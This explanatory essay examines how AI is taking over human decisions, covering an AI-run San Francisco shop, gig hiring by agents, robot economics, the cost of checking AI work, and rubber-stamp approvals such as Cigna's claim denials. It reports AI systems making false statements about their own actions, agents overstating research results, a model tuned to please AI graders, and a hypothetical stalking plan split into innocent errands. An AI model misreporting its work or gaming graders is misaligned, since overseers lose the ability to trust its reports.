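Petersson said in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* that Luna also struggled at times with permits and other legal matters. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it needed Andon Labs' approval for large purchases, changes to opening hours and new policies. Luna isn't a reliable source, since in the same interview it called itself the owner of the shop, which Andon Labs owns. But its account about needing approval fits what happened when it dismissed someone.

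The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his AI boss "a damn near non-entity".

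Luna's other mistakes were more ordinary. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions problems with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports, adds that Luna made false statements about its own actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Luna also promised to call a journalist back, though it could only receive calls.

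By late April the shop had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales. Its rent was around $7,500 a month. It had still not made a profit in August. In December it was still open, and a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model than the Sonnet 4.6 it used before. The shop's screen also displays an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21. Even if this is all the revenue since April, it would cover less than half the rent for the eight months to November.

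The shop is weak evidence about AI managers in general, because it is a single experiment and some customers come out of curiosity about the AI. But Luna had little trouble finding people to do the physical work. Most of its known problems were with decisions, such as what to order and when to act on a rule, and a better model could make those decisions better without needing a body.

Staff sometimes supplied judgement that the AI lacked, rather than only following its instructions. At a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, another agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays that Mona suggested using the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

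### Hiring a person for one errand

An agent can also hire people for a single task. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search a list of people by location, skill and hourly rate. According to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), the agent contacts one person or advertises the task to everyone, and the website holds the payment. The worker then uploads proof, usually a photograph with a time or location attached, and the website releases the money once the agent accepts the proof. Typical tasks include collecting a parcel and checking that a shop exists.

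The number of registered people is a poor guide to how much work they do. By 11 March, more than 590,000 people had signed up, but there were only 11,300 open tasks, or one for every 52 people. One founder said workers had completed about 5,500 jobs, fewer than one for every hundred people registered. The platform later reported more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, but that increase is weak evidence that demand for workers had grown.

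Some of the customers may not have been very autonomous either. A *Wired* journalist who offered to work for $5 an hour found almost nothing to do, and reported that people were closely directing some of the supposedly independent agents to promote their own start-ups. RentAHuman therefore shows that an agent can hire a stranger, but it doesn't show that many agents need to.

Hiring people this way may become more expensive. An Iranian lawyer writing in JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for treating the worker as an employee. The person or company behind the agent might then owe the worker the minimum wage.

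### How good and how cheap are robots?

Robots can already do some factory work that used to need human hands, but they are much less dependable in unfamiliar places. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and production lines are unusually predictable. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, though a simulation may leave out problems such as worn motors and slippery floors.

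The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 humanoid robot in 2024 at about $16,000, and the American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in 2025 at $20,000. At these prices, speed and reliability are now bigger obstacles than cost, as a rough calculation shows.

Suppose a $20,000 robot works 2,000 hours a year for three years, which comes to $3.33 an hour before electricity and repairs. It packs 60 parts an hour, while a worker paid $20 an hour packs 180. At 96% success the robot fails 2.4 times an hour, and if a person needs five minutes to put each failure right, that adds 12 minutes of human time, or $4. Packing 180 parts takes three robot-hours and costs

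3 × ($3.33 + $4) = $22

so the worker is slightly cheaper. If success rises to 99%, the human time falls to 3 minutes an hour and the cost to $13. A seemingly small improvement in reliability can therefore decide whether a factory keeps its packers.

Robot production is the other limit. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, but most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place that repeat a programmed movement. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If shipments doubled every year from that level, they would take about 13 years to reach 100 million a year.

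### Self-driving taxis

Self-driving taxis are the best-developed case of AI acting in public without a human operator on board, and they took a long time to spread. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. In 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in one of its cars, which had no steering wheel. The project became the company Waymo, which opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo took more than five more years to reach about 3,000 cars.

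Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time, or one for every 43 cars. They answer queries from the software or suggest a route when a car encounters something confusing, such as a road partly closed by firefighters, but they don't steer. This reverses the arrangement at Andon Market, because the machine does the physical work and a person occasionally supplies the judgement.

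The ratio leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars. In 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Waymo's rival Cruise employed about 1.5 operations staff for every vehicle, although that count covered much more than remote assistance. Small physical tasks can also be hard to automate. A car can't drive away if a passenger leaves a door open, so in early 2026 Waymo was paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to close doors.

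Other robots could spread faster than self-driving cars. A warehouse robot that drops a box rarely kills anyone, so its owner can start using it when it is less reliable, and without a city's permission. AI can also now do much of the programming that took Waymo's engineers years. But driving is one task with a few controls, while a care worker may have to lift a patient, cook a meal and find a pair of glasses in the same hour. Petersson guesses that AI could replace people completely in about two years at a company like Walmart and in five in health care. Both estimates look optimistic given the history of self-driving cars, at least for the physical work.

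### The industrial explosion

These timelines assume that people build the robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought consider what would happen if robots built them, and divide the change into three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** AI does the thinking, and people carry out its instructions. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
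2. **Robots replace the workers.** Automated factories build more robots and more factories. With today's physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, they estimate that the whole system could double about once a year.
3. **Very small machines take over.** Nanotechnology could eventually let machines copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

The first stage matters most for human decision-making, because AI could take over most of people's decisions while their physical work was still in great demand. For example, an AI might use a headset to guide an untrained person through repairing a power line. The worker's pay could even rise, for the same reason the physician's did when the rest of the insurer's work became cheap.

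The doubling time is how long the system takes to produce equipment equal to everything it started with. Growing from 100,000 robots to a billion takes about 13 doublings, or 13 years at one year each and 40 years at three. Davidson and Hadshar also expect doublings to get faster as manufacturers gain experience. If the first took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the last, all 13 would take less than five years. Starting with more robots would also shorten the time. The world's factories make roughly 90 million cars and trucks a year, and if they made that many robots instead, reaching a billion would take fewer than four doublings.

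These estimates are open to doubt. Andon Market is a tiny example of AI directing human workers, and so far the workers' job has been easy and the business has made no profit. A tenfold gain would require AI managers far better than the best human ones, and enough materials and machines for the workers to use. A car factory whose presses already run all day wouldn't produce ten times as much just because everyone there received perfect instructions.

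The one-year doubling time also has to hold for everything the robots need, including mines, power stations and chip factories. A new copper mine often takes more than a decade to open. If robot factories doubled every year but copper production doubled only every ten years, copper would soon limit robot production unless engineers found a substitute. The weak-link argument therefore applies to mines as well as physicians. Someone who shares Davidson and Hadshar's view could reply that much of a mine's delay comes from permits and cautious investors, and that both might change if a new mine could pay for itself in months. That is plausible for some countries, but the doubling time would then depend on politics as well as engineering.

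Owners would also have to reinvest nearly all the output. If they used half of it to make houses and cars for people, each doubling would take about twice as long. China's economy doubled roughly every seven years during its fastest decades, while reinvesting an unusually large share of its income. But it relied on human workers, whose number can't double in a year, so the comparison doesn't rule out faster growth with robots. The one-year figure is perhaps best read as what might be possible if nothing outside the factories slowed growth.

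### When can a worker refuse?

While AI depends on human hands, a worker can refuse an instruction, but that often does little more than delay the task. Suppose 99% of people would turn down some unpleasant errand. If an agent asks 500 of them and each decides independently, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

A website with hundreds of thousands of registered workers and few tasks makes those 500 requests easy to send. The pool has limits (RentAHuman told JURIST's commentator that its tasks weren't available in Iran, for example), but the agent needs only one willing person near the right address.

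Workers also can't refuse to take part in a harmful plan unless they can recognize it. JURIST describes how an agent could help a stalker by asking one person to report when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and another to note which car is parked at a third address. Each errand looks harmless, so even a conscientious worker might accept it. A shop assistant who sees the whole business can more easily notice that something is wrong, as the baristas in Stockholm did with the eggs.

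Refusal has more force when a task needs many particular people at once. If a power station needs 50 trained operators who can't be replaced in time, and each is 90% likely to cooperate, the chance that all 50 will is only about 0.5%. How soon workers must be replaced matters as much as how many are needed. Luna could probably replace a shop assistant within weeks, and the shop could survive being closed until then, but a hospital can't wait weeks for an anaesthetist. Workers who coordinate their refusals could also limit what whoever controls the AI can do.

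A professional's refusal can fail to stop a decision, even when her skill is scarce, if the person giving instructions can keep asking other professionals. Suppose a physiotherapist says a patient can't go home safely, and the insurer's software keeps sending others to assess him. If each has a 30% chance of saying the patient can manage, the chance that at least one of five says so is 83%. The insurer would get the answer it wanted without overruling anyone, unless a rule made it disclose the other four reports.

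Replacing workers with robots would remove the workers' power to refuse, but the robots' owners could still switch them off. Manufacturers might also be able to stop the robots by withholding spare parts or software updates. A few companies could then hold a power that had belonged to millions of workers, and a company is more likely than a shop assistant to know what the machines are doing.

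## How far does the need to check AI's work limit its use?

The need to check AI's work limits how much of that work people can safely rely on, but often does little to limit how much they use. An insurer that can't afford to check its software's denials may send them anyway. Checking is also much harder in some fields than in others. A computer can now check a long mathematical proof, but there is no comparable way to find out whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

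### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that once AI agents can do most work cheaply, people's capacity to verify that work will be the main limit on growth. In the simpler version of their model, every task has two costs:

cost to automate = *i* / *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *i* is how hard the task is to automate, *K* is computing power adjusted for how much useful knowledge AI can draw on, *w* is the expert's pay, *t* is the time until the result appears, and *S* is the expert's experience. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate, but it doesn't directly lower the cost of verifying the work, because experience takes years to build and some results take years to appear. A compiler finds some programming errors in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn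 that an investment was bad.

In the model, a long wait for the outcome makes verification expensive even if the expert spends only minutes on the task, because somebody is answerable for the outcome until it is known. Experience reduces the cost by helping the expert foresee the result. But if an expert with twice the experience charges three times as much, the cost of verification rises by half.

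A firm gains from automating a task when automation costs less than a person would charge. It can afford to verify the work when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on a check. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

### The four zones at an insurer

Suppose a person would charge the insurer $100 for any of the tasks below, and the insurer will spend up to $50 checking each one. Suppose also that each day spent waiting for the result adds $1 to the cost to verify.

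| Task | Cost to automate | Wait for the result | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a bill to the treatment records | $1 | 2 days | $2 | Safe industrial |
| Predicting whether the patient with the broken hip can go home | $2 | 180 days | $180 | Runaway risk |
| Fitting a walking frame in the patient's home | $400 | 30 days | $30 | Human artisan |
| Helping a family plan three years of care | $300 | 1,095 days | $1,095 | Pure tacit |

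The insurer can safely automate the bills, because software does the work for $1 and checking it costs $2. People keep the last two tasks for now because automating them costs too much. The prediction about the hip is the dangerous one to automate, because software makes it for $2 but nobody will know for months whether it was right.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do at a competitive cost, minus the share that people can afford to verify. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions. For example, if AI can do two of four tasks at a competitive cost and people can afford to verify two, the gap is zero. But if only one task is in both groups, the verifiable share is 25%. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that people can check everything AI does, and Catalini and colleagues accept that the gap can be negative while some automated work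 goes unchecked.

They expect the gap to widen as computing power grows. If AI could do all four tasks cheaply and nothing else changed, the gap would rise to 50%.

### Fewer people able to check

Catalini and colleagues also describe two processes that could make expert checkers scarcer. The first is the "missing junior loop". Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, and firms automate routine work first. In the model, experience eventually settles at

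*S* = (routine work + deliberate practice) / *d*

where *d* is the rate at which experience goes out of date or leaves with retiring workers. If automation removes three-quarters of routine work and nobody adds practice, three-quarters of the experience eventually disappears.

But the decline could be slow. If *d* is 10% a year, losing half the experience would take about 11 years. The insurer would then pay $2 instead of $1 for each day of waiting, so checking the walking frame would cost $60 and exceed its budget. OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success at two- to four-hour research tasks doubled in seven months, so AI's progress is likely to change the need for checkers well before the missing juniors do.

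There is some evidence that young workers are doing worse in occupations exposed to AI. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in these occupations, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the difference at 19% in August 2026. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. None of these studies measured whether fewer people can competently check AI's work.

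Firms could replace the lost experience with simulated practice, much as pilots train for engine failures. Catalini and colleagues recommend this but see it as limited, because an AI can also train in any simulator that reproduces a task perfectly.

The second process is the "codifier's curse", in which experts train their own replacements. Each time the insurer's physician corrects the software, she creates an example that the next version can learn from. Physicians as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but each one gains by selling hers, because another physician would probably supply similar ones if she didn't.

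### Why firms go ahead without checking

Limited capacity to check AI's work could slow its adoption if firms used only as much AI as they could check. Catalini and colleagues conclude that many firms will instead use AI without checking its work, because they receive the savings and other people bear much of the harm.

The $2 prediction about the hip saves the insurer $98. Suppose the software makes a harmful mistake in five more claims per hundred than a physician would, and each mistake costs the patient $4,000. The extra harm averages $200 a claim. If the insurer pays for only a fifth of that through appeals and lawsuits, its expected cost is $40 a claim, and it gains $58 by using the software. Patients and the insurer together lose $102. The insurer would have no financial reason to buy a $180 check, but if it had to pay for all of the harm, it would also gain nothing from using the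 software.

The paper calls the damage from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality, and calculates it as

damage = agents' work × share unchecked × share that departs from what people wanted

If agents did a million tasks, firms checked half of them, and 10% of the results weren't what people wanted, 50,000 bad results would go unchecked. Some would look fine for years. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply but much of it is worth little.

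The proposed remedies are stricter liability, better records of what agents do, and more training for the people who check them. Stricter liability would make firms spend more on checking, and insurers of AI errors might then demand checks too. Without such pressure, the need to check AI's work does little to slow the replacement of human decision-makers, because firms can skip the checks.

### Does checking have to stay expensive?

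The model is theoretical, and its cost curves are not estimated from data. In his newsletter *Import AI 447*, Anthropic co-founder Clark was particularly doubtful about the economic theory. He enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected that the formal sections were there more for show than for support.

One reason for doubt is how Catalini and colleagues define verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program passes an automated test, they count it as ordinary work that machines can do. Only checks that still need human judgement count as scarce, so verification will look hard to automate even if machines take over most of the checking people do today.

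In the model, unchecked AI work also has no productive value. But if unchecked software predicts correctly 95% of the time, most of its predictions are still useful. The physician who charges $100 for the same prediction also won't learn for six months whether she was right. The insurer already accepts that uncertainty from physicians, so it might reasonably accept it from software with a better record.

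Sampling can reduce the cost further. If 2% of the software's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake, whether the insurer made ten thousand decisions or ten million. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sample, but they treat sampling as a sign that checking has fallen behind. A sample shows roughly how often the software makes mistakes, but it doesn't correct those outside the sample, and it will probably miss a disastrous mistake that happens once in 100,000 decisions.

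Even the wait for a result depends partly on technology. In the model, better monitoring shortens the wait and lowers the cost to verify. How far it can do so is an empirical question, and the answer differs sharply among mathematics, software and research.

### Mathematics: a computer checks the proof

Mathematicians used to check a proof by reading it, which could take months for a long paper. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the resulting "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally verify every result they use. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets a computer check proofs. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules.

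Until recently, writing proofs in Lean code took so much expert labour that few mathematicians did it. AI now writes most of the code. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in February turning a paper into Lean was far from trivial and the code was very poor, but that the task became much easier over the next nine months. Taylor had little programming experience, but after about ten hours of lessons he could confirm that AI had translated his papers correctly. More than a dozen colleagues have since verified papers this way.

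Easier checking has also changed how Taylor works. A paper of more than 100 pages may have five or six parts that must fit together at the end. Confirming each part along the way lets its authors take bigger risks with the others.

When a proof is checked in Lean, the remaining human work is mostly to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 and later withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture from 1960, while the code proves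 only a corollary of that conjecture.

A statement can also be subtly wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A Lean version that mistakenly allows zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but it would accept a proof of a different statement that was true but not the intended theorem.

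An expert can spot the zero at a glance, but other statements are much harder to read. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Xena reports that about 5,600 lines of code contain the definitions that matter, and that Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. Still, reading 5,600 lines is far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

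Someone also has to run the code, and Lean itself can have bugs, including one its developers documented in August. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores. But running the code depends on hardware, so a shortage of experts doesn't slow it down.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a rush to translate all of mathematics into code could do lasting damage. Correct proofs built on badly chosen definitions may be hard for others to use. Choosing good definitions takes judgement, so some expert work would remain even if AI never made a logical error.

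### Software: tests catch some of it

Software is partly like mathematics in that automated tests can check a program in seconds. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so a change can pass them and still solve the wrong problem or be hard to maintain. In March 2026 METR reported that the maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions.

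Open-source projects still accept much of what AI writes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 changes that developers had made with Anthropic's Claude Code and proposed to such projects. Maintainers accepted 84% of them, compared with 91% of changes written by people. They accepted about 46% of all the Claude Code changes without revision. The changes were made with 2025 models, and developers had presumably discarded the worst attempts before proposing any.

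Review takes time even when the result is good. In METR's 2025 experiment, 16 experienced developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Faros AI reported in the same year that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more changes, while the time taken to review each one rose by 91%. The company sells software for tracking engineers' work, its figures show only a correlation, and much of the extra time may have been spent waiting. If the figures are roughly right, changes took longer to get through review, but these teams still nearly doubled their output.

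Some firms shorten the review queue by checking less. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, writes that code often ships even when nobody can realistically audit it all, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

A review bottleneck would probably show up at AI companies, where AI writes most of the code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic that found AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Either checking takes less effort there than Catalini and colleagues assume, or the company manages with less of it. Both would mean that the need to check has not slowed AI much.

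### Research: experts disagree about the answer

Research ideas are harder to check because it may take months to find out whether one is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed clearly and the researchers were confident.

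The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. The test used so few pairs that each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so even the best result was only narrowly above chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models that were better at other tasks, but they did not agree with experts more often. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

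The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing their choices, and 68% of the time afterwards on the choices they felt sure about. The 77% applies only to the clearest cases. Agreement is also only a proxy for being right, since a proposal that every expert likes can still fail. Human checking in this field is therefore expensive and unreliable, and an AI that disagreed with the experts might occasionally be right.

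AI does much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems with a measurable score. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI carried them out, and the model decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval was wide, from slightly better than the expert to more than four times better. The difference from TASTE fits the model of Catalini and colleagues well, since AI can learn the judgement too where feedback is quick and measurable.

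An AI that writes persuasive but unreliable reports can be more expensive to check than an incompetent one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the agents' write-ups overstated the results. Epoch's researchers could recognise the exaggeration because they had the human method for comparison. With no such comparison, a manager reading the same kind of report about a new problem would have to repeat some of the experiments.

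### Can AI check AI?

Using a second AI to check the work would remove much of the cost of checking. In Catalini and colleagues' model, such checks become cheaper as computing power grows, just as the original work does. They consider relying on these checks a trap, because two similar systems may make the same mistakes. Their equations include a large penalty for these shared errors, but its size is an assumption.

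An AI checker is less useful when it shares the software's blind spots. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A checker that catches 90% of errors, regardless of how they arose, leaves 10. If the checker shares the software's blind spot for 60 of the errors and catches 90% of the other 40, it leaves 64. A physician who catches only half of the 100 errors would leave 50, so she would be the better checker in that case, despite catching fewer of the 40 errors outside the blind spot.

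Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would match only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using a competitor's model as the checker may help less than expected.

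An AI can also learn to please the checker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that an AI reviewer of AI-written research papers "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviews that also examined the material behind the papers exposed three kinds of failure.

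The case for AI checkers is that a check need not repeat the original work. A flawed model can still correctly run a program, search for a cited document, or recalculate a total. It can also read every file when an insurer's physicians have time for only one in fifty. The proof checker Lean is the extreme example, because it applies fixed rules regardless of how convincing a proof sounds. Even an AI checker that misses 64 out of 100 errors catches 36 that would otherwise have gone through, provided the insurer doesn't dismiss its physicians because it has the checker.

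Having a second AI check the first one's decision helps mainly when the second has information the first lacked. If a patient's records don't mention the fourteen steps up to her front door, ten AI reviewers reading those records could all agree that she can go home. A photograph of the steps would do more to correct the decision than another reviewer would.

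## Does the person who must approve a decision really make it?

A person can approve a decision without making it, because signing takes much less time than judging. An insurer's physician who spends 6 minutes on each file can review 80 in an eight-hour day. If software prepares 800 files a day and the insurer hires nobody to help her, she has 36 seconds for each. She still signs every denial, so the insurer's records look the same as before.

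The insurer has a strong reason to let this happen. Once software does the other staff's work, cutting her review to 36 seconds makes the process about 53 times faster than it was originally, instead of 9.2 times. This almost removes the bottleneck, even though the rule behind it is still in force. If she only has time to read the software's summary, she can't notice what it left out.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

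In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is a total of 100 hours. Spending 6 minutes on each claim would have taken 30,000 hours, or about 90 doctors working full time for those two months.

Cigna's PxDx system was much simpler than today's AI. The company listed the diagnoses that justified each test or procedure, and a computer picked out claims that didn't match. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

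Quick signatures made it profitable for Cigna to deny claims it had previously paid. Former executives said processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay a small bill. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, which is less than a proper review would have cost. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

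Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system sped up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because the reviews came after treatment. Alan Muney, who helped create PxDx, described it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Opening the file adds little if the list is right. But one patient, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay, saying the test wasn't medically necessary. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

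In May 2023 a House committee demanded documents from Cigna about its use of an algorithm to deny health claims, which several state and federal regulators were already looking into, ProPublica reported. Patients also sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California, Dale Drozd, let part of their case proceed. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors did this by using the algorithm. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

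The court ruled on whether the patients had a plausible case, and it relied on the wording of the plans, which an insurer could change. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still exchanging evidence when they signed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August to extend their deadlines. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for November 2027.

Patients may also struggle to show how an insurer handled their claim, because a denial letter carries a doctor's name however long the doctor spent on it. The judge dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes the same difficulty in other lawsuits.

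### Why attention costs more as AI improves

An insurer that wanted a careful review could pay for one, but the price may rise as the software gets better. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School set out this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). A simplified version of the argument has five steps:

1. The AI gets a file wrong with probability *p*.
2. Reading a file carefully costs the physician effort worth *c*, and the insurer can't see whether she reads it or just clicks.
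3. The insurer therefore pays her an amount *R* for each file that turns out to be right.
4. If she reads carefully and catches every mistake, she gains *R* − *c*. If she clicks, she still gains *R* × (1 − *p*) on average, because the AI is usually right.
5. Reading is worth her while only if *R* is at least *c*/*p*.

If careful reading costs her $10 of effort and an uncaught mistake costs the insurer $50,000, the insurer faces these choices:

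| AI's error rate | Pay per file for careful review | Expected loss per file without review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $5,000 | Review |
| 1% | $1,000 | $500 | No review |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $50 | No review |

Moving from the first system to the second raises the insurer's cost from $100 a file to $500, even though the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes. The insurer might therefore delay the upgrade or prefer the less reliable system. With the third system, the insurer does best to drop the review and accept an occasional disaster. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists all three responses in its summary of the research. With the second and third systems, a review that cost only the $10 of effort would still be worthwhile, but the insurer cannot buy one at that price.

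More elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem, though they might make the cost grow more slowly. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, including random spot checks, the cost of keeping someone attentive grows without limit as the error rate falls. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum payment rises 100-fold under simple rules like the one above, but their minimum across all such rules only triples.

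In the model, the physician cares only about money and effort, and her pay can't go below zero. A real physician may also care about patients, and she could lose her licence. At an error rate of 1%, a $1,000 fine for each missed mistake would also keep her reading, without the high pay. But even careful reviewers miss mistakes, so she would want either compensation for the risk of a fine or a different job.

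### What people do with wrong advice

Experiments show that wrong advice from a machine can lead even experts to give up a right answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35% of the time (plausible range 22% to 49%).

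Adding a supporting citation to the wrong advice reduced how often physicians resisted it from 92% to 35%. Citations also made them more willing to accept correct advice, so physicians seem to have treated a citation as a sign of quality, whether or not it deserved their trust.

In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of 7%. Experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and in 38 of 560 assessments, wrong AI advice led them to drop a correct judgement about which side of a key threshold the sample fell on. Correct advice fixed a mistaken judgement in another 29, so the advice changed experts' minds for the worse more often than for the better. The 7% isn't comparable with the 35%, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right.

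Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they are still often misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built up trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

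Doctors in an ordinary clinic may be less easily swayed by AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received an AI's assessment before a consultation. Their notes did not differ detectably from other physicians' notes in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The trial didn't deliberately include wrong advice, so it can't show how they would have handled it. But these physicians could question and examine the patient themselves, whereas the insurer's physician sees only a file the software prepared.

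If people check an AI's work too little as it improves, the final decisions can get worse. For example, if an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches half its mistakes, 95% of the final decisions are correct. If a better version is right 94% of the time but the reviewer stops checking, that falls to 94%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that this can happen when people overestimate the AI. In the same model, better AI improves the joint result when people judge the AI accurately.

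### How programmers approve an agent's actions

Coding agents give a more detailed record of how people treat approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

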